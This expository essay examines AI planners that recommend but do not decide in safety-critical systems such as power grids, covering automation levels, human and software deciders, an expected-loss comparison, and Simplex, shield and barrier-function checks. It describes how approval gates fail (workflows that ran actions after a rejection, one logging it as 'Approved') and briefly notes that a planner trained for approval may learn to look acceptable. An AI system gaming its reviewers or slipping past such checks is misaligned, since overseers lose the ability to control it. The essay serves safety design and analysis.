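# AI planners that recommend but do not decide in safety-critical systems

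## Recommending, deciding and acting: what the terms mean

An AI planner is a learned system that works out which action or sequence of actions to take next. Safety-critical systems are those whose failure can kill people or cut off something that lives depend on, such as power grids, aircraft, hospital equipment and chemical plants. Engineers who add a planner to such a system often allow it only to propose actions. A person or a simpler, separately verified program then decides whether each action happens. Industry calls this "decision support" or "human in the loop", but people use both labels loosely, so two control rooms with the same label can run quite differently.

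A planner can search through far more options than a person can, but nobody can guarantee that a learned system will behave well in a situation it has never encountered. Letting the planner recommend but not decide may keep the benefit of the search without the risk, depending on exactly what the planner does and what it leaves to others.

### Four steps of control

Controlling a system takes four steps: sensing its state, proposing an action, deciding whether to take it, and executing it. A driver who sees a stopped car ahead and brakes does all four without noticing that they are separate. The distinctions become apparent when different people or machines perform different steps.

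The research literature usually divides the process slightly differently. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed four stages in 2000, which the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman lists in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020): acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on or choosing an action, and executing it. Their "decision" stage covers both proposing an action and settling on it. An AI that only advises does only the first, so it helps to separate the two. It also helps to group acquiring and analysing information as sensing.

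A *recommendation* is a proposed action that has no effect until a person or program accepts it. A *mandate* is an output that either executes itself or that its recipient has a duty to follow. The *final decision* is the last step at which a person or program can refuse the proposed action, and that person or program is the *decider*. An *override* occurs when the decider rejects or changes a recommendation. The *fallback* is what the system does after a refusal or when no decision comes in time.

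"Effect" here means effect on the real system. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial, describes a language-model agent called GridDebugAgent that repairs faults in a simulated power network. It queries the network, picks a corrective action, applies it, recalculates the power flows and checks for remaining violations, for up to 50 rounds. In one run, the agent disconnected a line, found the voltage too high at two points, turned down the generator settings and confirmed that no violations remained. Inside the simulator this is a *closed loop*, because the system measures, decides and acts without approval of each action. If an engineer then reads the resulting plan and chooses whether to use it on a real grid, the same output is a recommendation. If the same tools are connected to real generators, it becomes a mandate. The planner is the same in each case, so which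 term applies depends on how people have connected it to its surroundings.

### An overloaded line

A power-grid control room is a manageable example of all of this. A transmission line can carry only so much current before it overheats and expands. Operators call it congestion when the flow on a line exceeds its limit, or would exceed it if some other element failed. To relieve it, they can limit consumption, draw on batteries or pay power stations to change their output. They can also open and close switches in substations, which changes how the lines connect and moves part of the flow onto other routes.

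Switching is inexpensive, but there are a great many possible combinations. In *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) report that engineers still look for solutions by hand, using experience and testing each idea in a simulator. An AI planner can do this search for them.

Suppose an alarm reports an overloaded line and a planner suggests five possible switching actions. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes a working demonstration of roughly this kind, built on the game-playing algorithm AlphaZero and run on a simulated grid. The operator sees the state of the grid and a set of suggested actions, which arrive in less than a second. The suggestions take into account both how much each action would relieve the overload and whether the grid would still survive the loss of any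 single element afterwards, a standard engineers call N-1 security. The operator picks one, the system applies it, and the screen shows the new state.

How long the operator has depends on the line and on the remedy. Mussi and colleagues use the term "last time to decide" for the latest moment at which an action can start and still work:

last time to decide = deadline − time the action needs to take effect

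In a hypothetical case where the line will disconnect 15 minutes after the alarm and switching takes 4 minutes, the operator must decide by minute 11. Before then, the operator has to wait for the planner's suggestions, read and question them, and perhaps phone a neighbouring control centre. If the planner takes ten minutes to answer instead of one second, the operator still formally makes the decision but has almost no time to judge the suggestions.

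If the operator never responds, the line disconnects automatically. Its power then shifts onto other lines and may overload them too, at worst causing a large blackout. An operator who dislikes all five suggestions can go back to searching by hand for as long as time allows. Either fallback can cause harm, and anyone who argues that a planner is safe because an operator can always reject its suggestions needs to account for that.

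The *safe set* is the set of states from which a safe course of action is still available. If the grid could not survive losing the overloaded line, it leaves the safe set when the last time to decide on the quickest remedy passes, some minutes before anything visibly breaks. Refusing a bad suggestion at minute 5 keeps the grid safe only if a better action exists and the operator can find it by minute 11.

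A real tool of this type works at a gentler pace. TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, has put a system called GridOptions into a control room. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues (2024), in *GridOptions Tool*, describe it as recommending switching actions for the day ahead and for later the same day, so its users have hours where the operator in the example has minutes. Its reach is modest: *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) puts it at eight substations, though even simple switching strategies there could cut line congestion by 10 to 20 percent. (GridOptions finds its plans by an optimisation search, so it fits the definition of a learned planner only loosely. The division of labour is the same.)

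The operators carry out the chosen plan themselves. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) call this "AI-assisted full human control" in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*. They distinguish it from joint decision-making, in which the person and the AI can each act independently, and from full AI control, in which the AI runs whole functions and the person only directs them. They say GridOptions offers only AI-assisted full human control.

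### Scales of automation

Attempts to grade such arrangements go back to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which studied how control of remotely operated underwater machines changes with the degree of automation. Its ten-level scale became the standard reference. The table paraphrases the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens popularised in 2000, and its last column applies the scale to the overloaded line.

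| Level | What the computer does | If the operator does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The line disconnects |
| 2 | Shows all the possible actions | The line disconnects |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The line disconnects |
| 4 | Suggests one | The line disconnects |
| 5 | Suggests one and executes it if the person approves | The line disconnects |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then executes | The computer switches |
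| 7 | Executes, then always informs the person | The computer switches |
| 8 | Executes, and informs the person if asked | The computer switches |
| 9 | Executes, and informs the person if it decides to | The computer switches |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The computer switches |

The description "it only recommends" fits every level from 2 to 5, because the person makes the final decision at each of them. It leaves out how much of the choosing the computer has done before the person sees anything, which differs from level to level.

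Suppose a system has twenty switches that can each be open or closed. They allow 2²⁰ combinations, a little over a million. Most would be useless or dangerous, and nobody wants those displayed. But a planner that shows five has excluded the rest without the operator's review, and the operator can reject only those five. If the best action is missing from the list, the omission gives the operator nothing to override, and the operator may never learn that anything went wrong.

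Short lists of this sort are normal. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied the ten levels to 36 papers on software in which a person and an artificial agent analyse data together. In 20 of them, the agent offered a few options instead of the full set. Data analysis is very different from grid control, so the proportion may not be the same there, but the reason for shortening the list, that people cannot read a million entries, surely applies to both.

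Two lists of equal length can also offer very different amounts of choice, since five variants of one plan amount to a single suggestion. GridOptions searches for plans that differ in kind and that strike different balances between grid security and switching complexity, and it sets out their advantages and drawbacks for comparison. When Leyli-abadi and colleagues assessed it, operators could not enter a plan of their own and compare it with the tool's. Adding that feature would give operators considerably more control, but GridOptions would still be at level 3 on the ten-level scale.

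Shneiderman similarly objects that a single scale from human control to computer autonomy implies that more of one must mean less of the other. Shneiderman proposes two separate dimensions, so that a design can aim for high levels of both automation and human control. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agree that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often fail there. The levels are still useful for describing what a computer is allowed to do, but they are not a reliable way to predict what its operator will do.

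### A person or a program as decider

The definition of a final decision allows a program to make it instead of a human. A *software check* is such a program. It is simpler than the planner, is verified separately, and accepts, alters or refuses each proposal. In the grid example, it could calculate the power flows that each switching action would produce and refuse any action that would leave a line above its limit.

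The methods needed for such a check already exist. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, compared the available tools for optimising how a grid is connected. It found that every vendor could search with a fast approximate calculation and then validate the result with a fuller one. NESO considered this method mature, but judged the user interfaces underdeveloped for control rooms.

A validation step is the decider if it comes after the operator and can block a command the operator has approved. If it only filters the list before the operator sees it, the operator still has the last chance to refuse and is the decider. Many designs have both kinds of step, so it takes some care to identify which one a safety claim rests on.

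Engineers need different evidence to trust a software check than to trust a human operator. For a software check, they have to show that its rule is right, that its model matches the real grid and that it answers in time. They can attempt proofs or run it on a million test cases. For an operator, they have to show that the person has the time, information and willingness to refuse a recommendation, and they cannot test a tired person on a million cases. But the operator may know things that no model contains, such as an approaching storm or a protest near a substation. Mussi and colleagues see this as a use for human review in railway control, where dispatchers can judge an AI's rescheduling plans against circumstances that the system does not represent. They also consider it an open question how far adequate human oversight is feasible.

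Human deciders are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. A software check does not have this bias, but if its rule wrongly allows a bad proposal, it will approve that proposal every time. Both kinds of decider also impose a *capability cost*, which is the performance lost because the planner is not allowed to make the final decision. Examples include time spent waiting for approval and good actions that the decider rejects.

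### Three hard cases

Suppose the grid company requires operators to carry out the planner's top suggestion whenever a line exceeds its limit. The suggestion is then a mandate, because the operator is not permitted to refuse, and a refusal that would break the rules cannot count as part of the design. This is true even though the screen is unchanged, operators still work the switches, and the arrangement looks like level 3 on the ten-level scale. Pilots are in a similar position with certain collision-avoidance advisories. Neither the software's label nor the fact that a person carries out the action shows whether the system is only recommending.

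A tool that shows one suggestion instead of five, with an "accept" button under it, is at level 5, which air traffic control calls "management by consent". The output is still a recommendation, since nothing happens until the operator presses the button, but the operator is in a weaker position to decide, for two reasons. The operator has no other suggestion to compare it with, so judging it means starting an analysis from scratch while the line heats up. The operator also decides and executes with the same button press. NESO found that the tools it studied had no connection to the systems that run the grid, so an operator who likes a suggestion has to enter the switching separately and gets a second look at it while doing so. A one-click design removes that second look. GridOptions shows a range of options with evidence for and against each, partly because its makers wanted to avoid advice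 that people can only accept or reject.

The last case is level 6, an action that executes unless someone objects. The operator can stop it during the countdown, so a human still has the final decision until the countdown ends. But the output takes effect without anyone's acceptance, which makes it a mandate with a veto attached. The screen could be almost identical to the one with the "accept" button, but the two rules differ in what happens when the operator does not respond. If the operator has stepped away from the desk, the line is lost under the "accept" rule. Under the veto rule, the planner's switching goes ahead, which may well save the line if the plan is good and may start the cascade if it is not.

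## The argument that an AI planner which only recommends is safe

The idea that a planner is safe as long as it only recommends usually appears as a rule, with little argument. In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, the American cyber-security agency CISA, its Australian counterpart ASD's ACSC and seven partner agencies advise owners of critical infrastructure to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop. They add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there. The pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA similarly ask, in *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, that an AI system "only present options to a pilot, never a fixed outcome". *Human-controllable AI* (2025) applies the rule to surgical robots and autonomous weapons, where AI would serve only as a support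 tool.

Others want a program to make the final decision. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe a system their own company built. Learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks each consequential action against hard limits, and a validated physics calculation decides. A person can still override the decision.

The agencies also want testing and fail-safes, and the pilots want AI certified to the same standard as any other aircraft system, so neither group relies on the limit alone. But the limit carries a lot of the weight, and it can only make a system safe if five things are true:

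1. No proposal takes effect except through the decider.
2. The decider can tell dangerous proposals from good ones.
3. The decider has the time and authority to refuse.
4. Refusal leaves the system safe.
5. The planner's errors are independent of the decider's.

If all five held perfectly, the worst a dangerous proposal could do is waste some time.

*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) shows how engineers try to secure these conditions in an assistant planned for a particle detector at CERN. At first, the assistant will only read data and give advice. Later, it may propose a few pre-approved commands, such as resetting a particular group of circuit boards. It will show the operator its reasons and a preview of the low-level operations, and nothing will run until the operator confirms. A separate program will then check the command against the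 current state of the equipment and block it if, for example, there is a conflicting alarm. Each premise can still fail even in this careful design.

### Getting past the decider

A badly wired system can still carry out a rejected action. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, using public workflows made with n8n, a tool for linking software services. They ran each workflow twice from the same starting point, once with the answer "Approve" and once with "Reject". Of the 59 workflows they could compare, four carried out the action after a rejection. Three of these did not test the answer. The fourth followed its rejection branch and then recorded the status as "Approved". All four had an approval step, so an inspector who checked only that one existed would have passed them.

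These workflows did things like answering customers and publishing social media posts, so 4 in 59 is not an estimate for power stations. The fault lay in the software around the models, and that finding seems more transferable. When the researchers separately gave three language models 300 rejections between them, no rejected action went through. Approvals also went missing in tests that paused and resumed work in CrewAI, a framework for running AI agents, where 336 of 672 approved actions never ran. Losing an approval is as bad as ignoring a refusal if the approved action would have saved an overloaded line.

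These are ordinary engineering faults with standard remedies. Engineers can make the decider the planner's only route to the equipment. *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (2026) proposes a separate layer that imposes authorisation, timing and safety constraints before any action reaches the physical system. Engineers can also repeat the approve-and-reject test on their own installation, watching what the equipment does instead of what the log records. This premise is probably the easiest of the five to secure.

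The argument has one gap that restricting the planner's connections to other systems cannot close. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that even an AI that only answers questions affects the world, because people act on the answers. For example, a grid operator might read a planner's forecast and phone a neighbouring control centre to ask for help. The operator would then have acted on the planner's output without anything passing through the approval screen.

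### Recognising a dangerous proposal

If the decider can judge plans as well as the planner can, the planner may be unnecessary. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises this problem for schemes in which one AI guards another: why use the untrusted system if its guard has to be just as capable?

The usual answer is that checking a plan is much easier than finding one. A planner may have to search a million switch combinations, but testing one of them against the line limits takes a single power-flow calculation. The decider only needs to know whether a plan is dangerous, not whether it is the best available. This is a good answer for dangers that someone has written into the check, but not for others, such as switching on a line that a repair crew is working on.

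Human deciders can notice the crew, but they may be unable to evaluate the rest of the plan. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI in software security, describes approval by people who cannot competently assess what they approve as theatre. To help operators test for this, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends mixing deliberately faulty proposals with real ones, blocking the faulty ones before they can do harm, and counting how many the reviewers catch. It also suggests recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, since a reviewer who consistently approves everything within seconds provides little evidence for this premise.

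A harder problem arises when individually harmless steps cause harm in combination. In a banking example built by Deng and colleagues, a person approved a transfer on condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account. Before the transfer ran, another authorised payment went out, so the transfer would now breach the reserve. The software executed the transfer anyway in all four test episodes where this happened. The remedy here is to repeat the check at the moment of execution, against the system's current state.

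Repeating the check for each action isn't always enough. Suppose a planner proposes three actions in an afternoon, each of which relieves a line by drawing on the same batteries. Every line is within its limit after each action, but the third empties the batteries, and the next fault will cause a blackout that nobody can prevent. A check of line limits alone would pass all three actions. To refuse the third, the check would have to test whether the grid would remain in the safe set. Working that out means searching through future faults and remedies, which is the kind of work that made the planner attractive. The claim that checking is easier than planning is therefore weaker when the danger comes from a sequence of actions rather than a single one. TechTarget's *Why AI systems need a boundary between reasoning and execution* describes a slower version of this problem in business software,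 where each step looks correct in isolation while the whole system drifts from what the organisation intended.

### Time and authority to refuse

The power to refuse an AI planner's recommendation is useless if it comes after the last moment to decide. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) likewise list too little time to react as one way people lose control of a system, which they say can happen without superintelligence.

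A high volume of recommendations also weakens human review. An operator can investigate one recommendation an hour but not two hundred. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* even argues that approving every action at high volume catches fewer errors than letting the AI act within firm bounds and auditing a sample. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* concludes that when approval is a formality, the system operates at a higher level of autonomy than its documents state.

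Operators can also have less freedom to refuse a recommendation than their formal authority suggests. An operator who refuses one and turns out to be wrong has to explain it alone, whereas one who accepts a bad recommendation can point to the software. ECA and IFALPA worry about this incentive. If pilots and AI share decisions and nobody is sure who is liable, they expect people to act to avoid liability, even when another choice would be better for the flight. They propose keeping the operator's control in proportion to the operator's responsibility.

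The best reply to the problem of time is to match the decider to the time available. A program can refuse a recommendation in milliseconds, and a person can do it well given minutes or hours. For AI that only advises, the agencies suggest feeding its recommendations into a plant's existing change-management process, which is deliberately slow. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* accepts that more autonomy is justified when there is too little time for competent review. I think this reply works, but it narrows the argument, because a human decider then supports a safety claim only for decisions that can wait.

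### When inaction is the danger

Refusing a planner's recommendation is often the cautious choice. If the planner suggests a cheaper way to run a healthy grid, for example, the operator can decline and lose only a little money. But when the system is already in trouble, the operator can't assume that refusing is safe.

In the earlier example, a line will disconnect 15 minutes after an alarm, and the operator has 11 minutes to decide. At minute 10 the planner produces its only suggestion. The operator cannot tell whether it is sound and so, following the training, turns it down. Four or five minutes later the line disconnects. The safety arrangement worked as designed, since the planner did nothing by itself and the operator refused an action that nobody could vouch for, but the grid may still go down. A doctor who is unsure about the dose on the screen while a patient's blood pressure is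 collapsing faces a similar problem, because holding off is also a treatment decision.

This seems to me the most serious objection to the argument, because it undermines the assumption that made a planner that only recommends sound safe. Limiting what the planner may do protects people from its actions, but not from whatever was already going wrong.

Defenders can answer that refusal should lead to a prepared fallback. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend fail-safe mechanisms that return an AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. Christian Agrell, who directs AI research at the certification company DNV, argues for similar barriers in Digi.no's *Vi må bygge systemer som tåler at KI feiler* (2026) ("We must build systems that tolerate AI failing"). He notes that designers of autonomous and remotely controlled ships already provide for a safe state when important functions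 fail. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an AI that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and shows this to the operators. An independent emergency shutdown system, built on conventional safety logic, provides the protection and works even if the operators ignore the AI completely.

How good this answer is depends on whether refusal is safe, which depends mostly on the equipment and has little to do with the AI. Shutting down a hydrogen installation generally makes it safer. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe shutdown, and shutting down a power grid is itself the accident.

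Manual control has a further weakness as a fallback. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating a process while leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions may increase the problems with the human operator instead of removing them. One reason, according to the agencies' guidance, is that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. A fallback that worked at installation may therefore not work five years later, even if the software hasn't changed.

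### Shared blind spots

Suppose 1 in 100 of a planner's proposals is dangerous, and tests show that the decider misses 1 in 10 dangerous proposals. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, about 1 proposal in 1,000 will be both dangerous and accepted. But if the decider's misses fall on exactly the situations that the planner gets wrong, the rate stays at 1 in 100, because the decider catches none of the dangerous proposals. The decider's test score could be the same in both cases, so the relevant measure is how often it accepts the mistakes that this particular planner makes.

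Grosvenor and colleagues use this to rule out relying on a model's confidence in its own output as a safety check, since that confidence shares every blind spot of the model. They cite nuclear plants, where the main worry about digital controls is a software fault common to every identical copy, and the established defence is to build the copies differently. But different software can still depend on the same measurements. In the hydrogen system, the AI and the shutdown logic can take the same inputs, so a faulty gas sensor could cause errors in both.

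People seem the obvious source of independence, but how independent they are depends partly on what they can see for themselves. The European Cockpit Association, in *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety*, calls the pilot the "safety conscience" of air transport and an independent decision-maker. A pilot who can look out of the window has some claim to independence, but an operator who sees only what the planner displays has a much weaker one.

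*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes a person who authorises an automated action by combining the automation's information with additional information of their own. Without that additional information, the decision can only reflect what the automation supplied. If the planner has misread a meter and draws the grid from that reading, even a diligent operator will study an inaccurate picture and approve the wrong action. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that operators who rely too much on AI can miss safety-critical information when the AI misses it.

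One popular remedy, which ECA and IFALPA want, is for the system to show how it selected its options and how confident it is. This helps an operator catch bad reasoning but does little about bad data, because the explanation comes from the same source as the error. Another, which the agencies recommend, is to train staff to check AI output against alternative sensors, which can be as simple as a voltage reading or their own senses. This seems the better remedy for this premise because it gives the operator information the planner didn't supply.

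Independence can also wear away during training, since a planner trained to win approval may learn to look acceptable.

### Comparing recommendation with direct execution

No real control room will fully satisfy all five premises. That leaves the more modest claim that a planner does less harm if it only recommends than if it acts, which can be checked with some algebra.

Such comparisons are fairly old. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes a program that read a user's email and had to choose between opening the calendar, asking first and doing nothing. Horvitz assigned values to action and inaction, both for when the user wanted help and for when the user did not, and the program chose by expected value. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a similar criterion for whether a person or a machine should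 detect failures, based on how often each misses failures or raises false alarms, how serious those errors are and how common failures are.

For a planner, the comparison needs seven quantities:

- *e* is the chance that a proposal is dangerous.
- *a* is the chance that the decider accepts a dangerous proposal.
- *r* is the chance that the decider rejects a good one.
- *H* is the harm done by a dangerous action.
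- *F* is the loss under the fallback, after the decider refuses a dangerous proposal.
- *L* is the loss from forgoing a good action.
- *d* is the cost of the delay that approval adds.

Count a good action, carried out at once, as a loss of zero. If the planner executes everything directly, harm comes only from the dangerous proposals:

expected loss, direct execution = eH

If the planner only recommends, the decider accepts some dangerous proposals at a cost of H and refuses the rest at a cost of F. The decider also refuses some good ones at a cost of L, and every proposal has to wait:

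expected loss, recommendation = e[aH + (1 − a)F] + (1 − e)rL + d

Recommending is better when the second total is smaller than the first. Subtracting one from the other and collecting terms gives:

**e(1 − a)(H − F) > (1 − e)rL + d**

The left side is the harm that refusals prevent. The right side is what the arrangement costs in good actions lost and in time.

In a made-up example, one proposal in a hundred is dangerous (e = 1%), the decider accepts 60% of the dangerous proposals and rejects 10% of the good ones, and a dangerous action does 100 units of harm. The fallback and the delay add no loss. Direct execution then has an expected loss of 1.0 per proposal. If forgoing a good action loses 5 units (L = 5), recommending has an expected loss of 0.6 + 0.495 = 1.095, which is slightly worse. If L = 2, the expected loss is 0.6 + 0.198 = 0.798, which is better. The two approaches break even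 when L is about 4.

| Illustrative case | Direct execution | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| L = 5 | 1.0 | 1.095 |
| L = 2 | 1.0 | 0.798 |
| L = 2, but only 1 proposal in 1,000 is dangerous | 0.1 | 0.260 |
| Emergency: L = 50 and F = 50 | 1.0 | 5.75 |

In the third row, the planner is ten times safer and everything else is unchanged. Approval now does more harm than good, because the decider has very few dangerous proposals to catch and still rejects a tenth of the good ones. Better planners will therefore weaken the case for requiring approval, even if nobody becomes careless.

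The last row is an emergency. In the ordinary cases F is zero and L is not, which makes sense if nothing needed doing and a good proposal was only an opportunity. When something must be done, any refusal leaves the system in the same trouble, so both losses are large and requiring approval looks terrible. This doesn't mean that planners should take over in emergencies, because the row keeps e at 1% and a planner may well make far more errors in an unfamiliar crisis. With these numbers, e would have to be roughly 20% before recommending came out ahead.

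The cost of delay needs a more careful model than a single number. With L = 2, a delay cost of just over 0.2 per proposal would cancel the benefit of approval. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) used an example in which the cost of waiting grows exponentially, reasoning that a big delay is much worse than a small one. They found that the more often a strategy passed control back and forth between person and machine, the less its expected value depended on how fast that cost grew or how likely the person was to respond. A system could ask the operator first and hand the decision to something else if the operator doesn't answer.

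### What the inequality leaves out

An average is a poor guide to rare catastrophes. A one-in-a-million chance of losing a million units adds 1.0 to the expected loss per proposal, as much as everything else in the first example combined. A test of a few thousand proposals could not distinguish that chance from zero. People may also reasonably refuse to treat one national blackout as equal to many small faults with the same total loss.

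The inequality also treats each proposal as a separate event. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models errors as spreading through later unreviewed actions, so that harm per action grows with the share of actions that go unreviewed. The best policy can then be to review only some actions. In the paper's example of a low-stakes agent, where the harm from an unreviewed action starts at a third of the cost of a review, it is best to review about a fifth of the actions. Where the harm is greater than the cost of a review, as one would expect in most safety-critical work, the best policy under the model is to review every action.

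A designer also cannot adjust these quantities separately. Telling operators to be more suspicious should lower *a* but will usually raise *r*. A slower, more thorough check may improve both but increase *d*.

The inequality leaves out accountability. After an accident, investigators, courts and bereaved families want to know who decided, and telling them that the expected loss was lower does not answer that question. A company could reasonably keep a person in charge for that reason, even where the calculation slightly favours direct execution. But the reason holds only if the person could really have refused, because an operator given ten seconds and one button can be blamed for a decision they never controlled.

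## Software that checks the planner's proposals

A software check is the natural way to decide whether to accept a proposal when an operator would have no time to judge it. The check also applies the same rule at any hour. Regulators increasingly ask for independent checks, and Google's data centres use two layers of verification between an AI and the cooling plant.

The check has to establish that the system will still be in the safe set after each action, as the example of the emptied batteries showed. This is easy to calculate for a vehicle approaching an obstacle, because its safe course is to brake.

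### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, has three parts. One is a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, which here is the AI planner. Another is a simpler controller that engineers have verified. Between them sits a decision module, which hands control to the verified controller when, as Grosvenor and colleagues put it, the system approaches the boundary of its safe envelope. In a basic version, the module repeats four steps:

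1. Measure the current state.
2. Calculate where the system could be at the next check if the planner gave its worst possible command.
3. Test whether the backup controller could still keep the system safe from there.
4. If it could, pass on the planner's command. If not, send the backup's command instead.

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at up to 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, or 400/10 = 40 metres. The backup controller's only action is to brake fully. The planner can accelerate by up to 2 m/s², and the module checks twice a second.

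The worst the planner can do before the next check is accelerate fully for half a second. The vehicle would then have covered 10.25 metres and reached 21 m/s, from which it needs another 44.1 metres to stop. So the module can leave the planner in control as long as the obstacle is at least 54.35 metres away. If it checked ten times a second, 42.8 metres would be enough. A slow check therefore gives up more than 11 metres of usable road. (*Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* proposes putting such checks on a reprogrammable chip so that their timing is predictable, but the idea has no prototype yet.)

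This calculation does not depend on how the planner works, so the planner can be a neural network of any size. In *ADMITBench*, Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) cite a version called Black-Box Simplex, which extends the method to controllers whose internals are unavailable. Each command is a recommendation, even though the planner appears to be driving, because the module can refuse it before it reaches the engine or the brakes.

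Engineers cannot build a Simplex system without a verified backup, so they must also decide in advance what the system will do after it rejects a proposal. This limits where they can use Simplex, because few systems have a backup as simple as braking to a halt on an empty road.

### Removing the unsafe actions

The Simplex module would already be braking hard at 52 metres from the obstacle, even if the planner had not proposed accelerating, because accelerating is the planner's worst possible command and would be unsafe there. A *shield* tests each available action separately and removes only the unsafe ones, so the planner can still choose among the rest.

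| Action for the next half second | Distance covered | Speed afterwards | Total distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 10.25 m | 21 m/s | 54.35 m |
| Hold speed | 10 m | 20 m/s | 50 m |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 9.4 m | 17.5 m/s | 40 m |

At 52 metres, the shield removes acceleration and leaves the other two. At 45 metres only braking is left.

A formula gives the safe set for this vehicle. Where there is no formula, a computer can sometimes find the safe set by working backwards through a finite list of states. It first marks the states that count as accidents as unsafe. It then marks every state from which outside events could force the system into an unsafe state whatever the controller does, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The unmarked states are the safe set, and the shield removes any action that could lead out of it.

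Sometimes this calculation leaves nothing, usually because a person shares the workspace and could always do something dangerous. Tumova and Dimarogonas (2015) studied this case in *Synthesizing least-limiting guidelines for safety of semi-autonomous systems*. In their example, a robot and a worker assemble parts at the same bench. Engineers can program the robot never to reach for a piece the worker is holding, but they can't control what the worker does, so the method finds the smallest set of moves the worker has to avoid, such as reaching for a piece in the robot's grip. If the worker follows that advice, safety is guaranteed within the model.

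They distinguish hard advice from soft advice. *Hard advice* forbids a move that would make an accident unavoidable. The person can ignore *soft advice* without making the system unsafe, but may face more restrictions later. Soft advice can still be worth giving. In one of their examples, a single extra restriction at the start avoids a restriction on every later turn.

Tumova and Dimarogonas restrict the person and leave the rest to the machine, which is the reverse of checking a planner. Software checks can still use the distinction between an action that leads to a crash and one that would leave fewer options later. A check might refuse both, but an operator should not be able to approve the first and could reasonably have the authority to approve the second. If both rules have the same status, the check will block actions it has no safety reason to block.

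### Adjusting a command: control barrier functions

Acceleration comes in degrees, and a shield that can only strike actions off a list is clumsy in such cases. A *control barrier function* lets the check alter a command by as little as possible instead. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of robot safety, name these functions and shields as two formal ways of bounding what a robot can do. The method uses five symbols:

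- *x* is the state of the system. For the vehicle, it consists of the distance *d* to the obstacle and the speed *v*.
- *u* is the command. Here it is the acceleration, which is negative when the vehicle brakes.
- *h(x)* is the barrier function, a number that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside.
- *dh/dt* is the rate at which *h* changes in state *x* under command *u*.
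- *α* (alpha) is a positive number that the engineers choose, in units of "per second".

The check accepts a command only if

**dh/dt ≥ −α h(x)**

The safety margin *h* may shrink, but the maximum rate at which it may shrink falls as *h* gets smaller, and at zero it may not shrink at all. A system that starts inside the safe set and always obeys this condition stays there. If the planner's command meets the condition, the check passes it on unchanged. Otherwise the check substitutes the nearest command that does.

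For the vehicle, a suitable margin is the gap that would remain if it braked fully now. With *b* as the braking rate, that is

h = d − v²/(2b)

The distance to the obstacle shrinks at speed *v*, and accelerating also lengthens the stopping distance, at a rate of *vu/b*. So

dh/dt = −v − vu/b

Putting this into the condition and solving for *u* gives the highest acceleration that the check will accept:

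u ≤ b(αh/v − 1)

The table uses the same vehicle as before, with α = 0.5. The planner wants to accelerate at 1 m/s² throughout.

| Distance to obstacle | Margin *h* | Highest acceleration allowed | Command sent to the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | +2.5 m/s² | +1 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 | 0 |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

The vehicle slows gradually instead of braking hard at the last moment. But the check starts interfering at around twice the stopping distance, though a larger α delays this. With α = 1, the vehicle could still hold its speed at 60 metres.

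This method assumes that the condition holds continuously, so a computer that checks at intervals needs some extra margin, as in the Simplex example. It also assumes that some command always satisfies the condition. Full braking does so for this vehicle, but engineers protecting a chemical reactor would have to prove that its valves and pumps can always satisfy the condition too.

### Checks made of written rules

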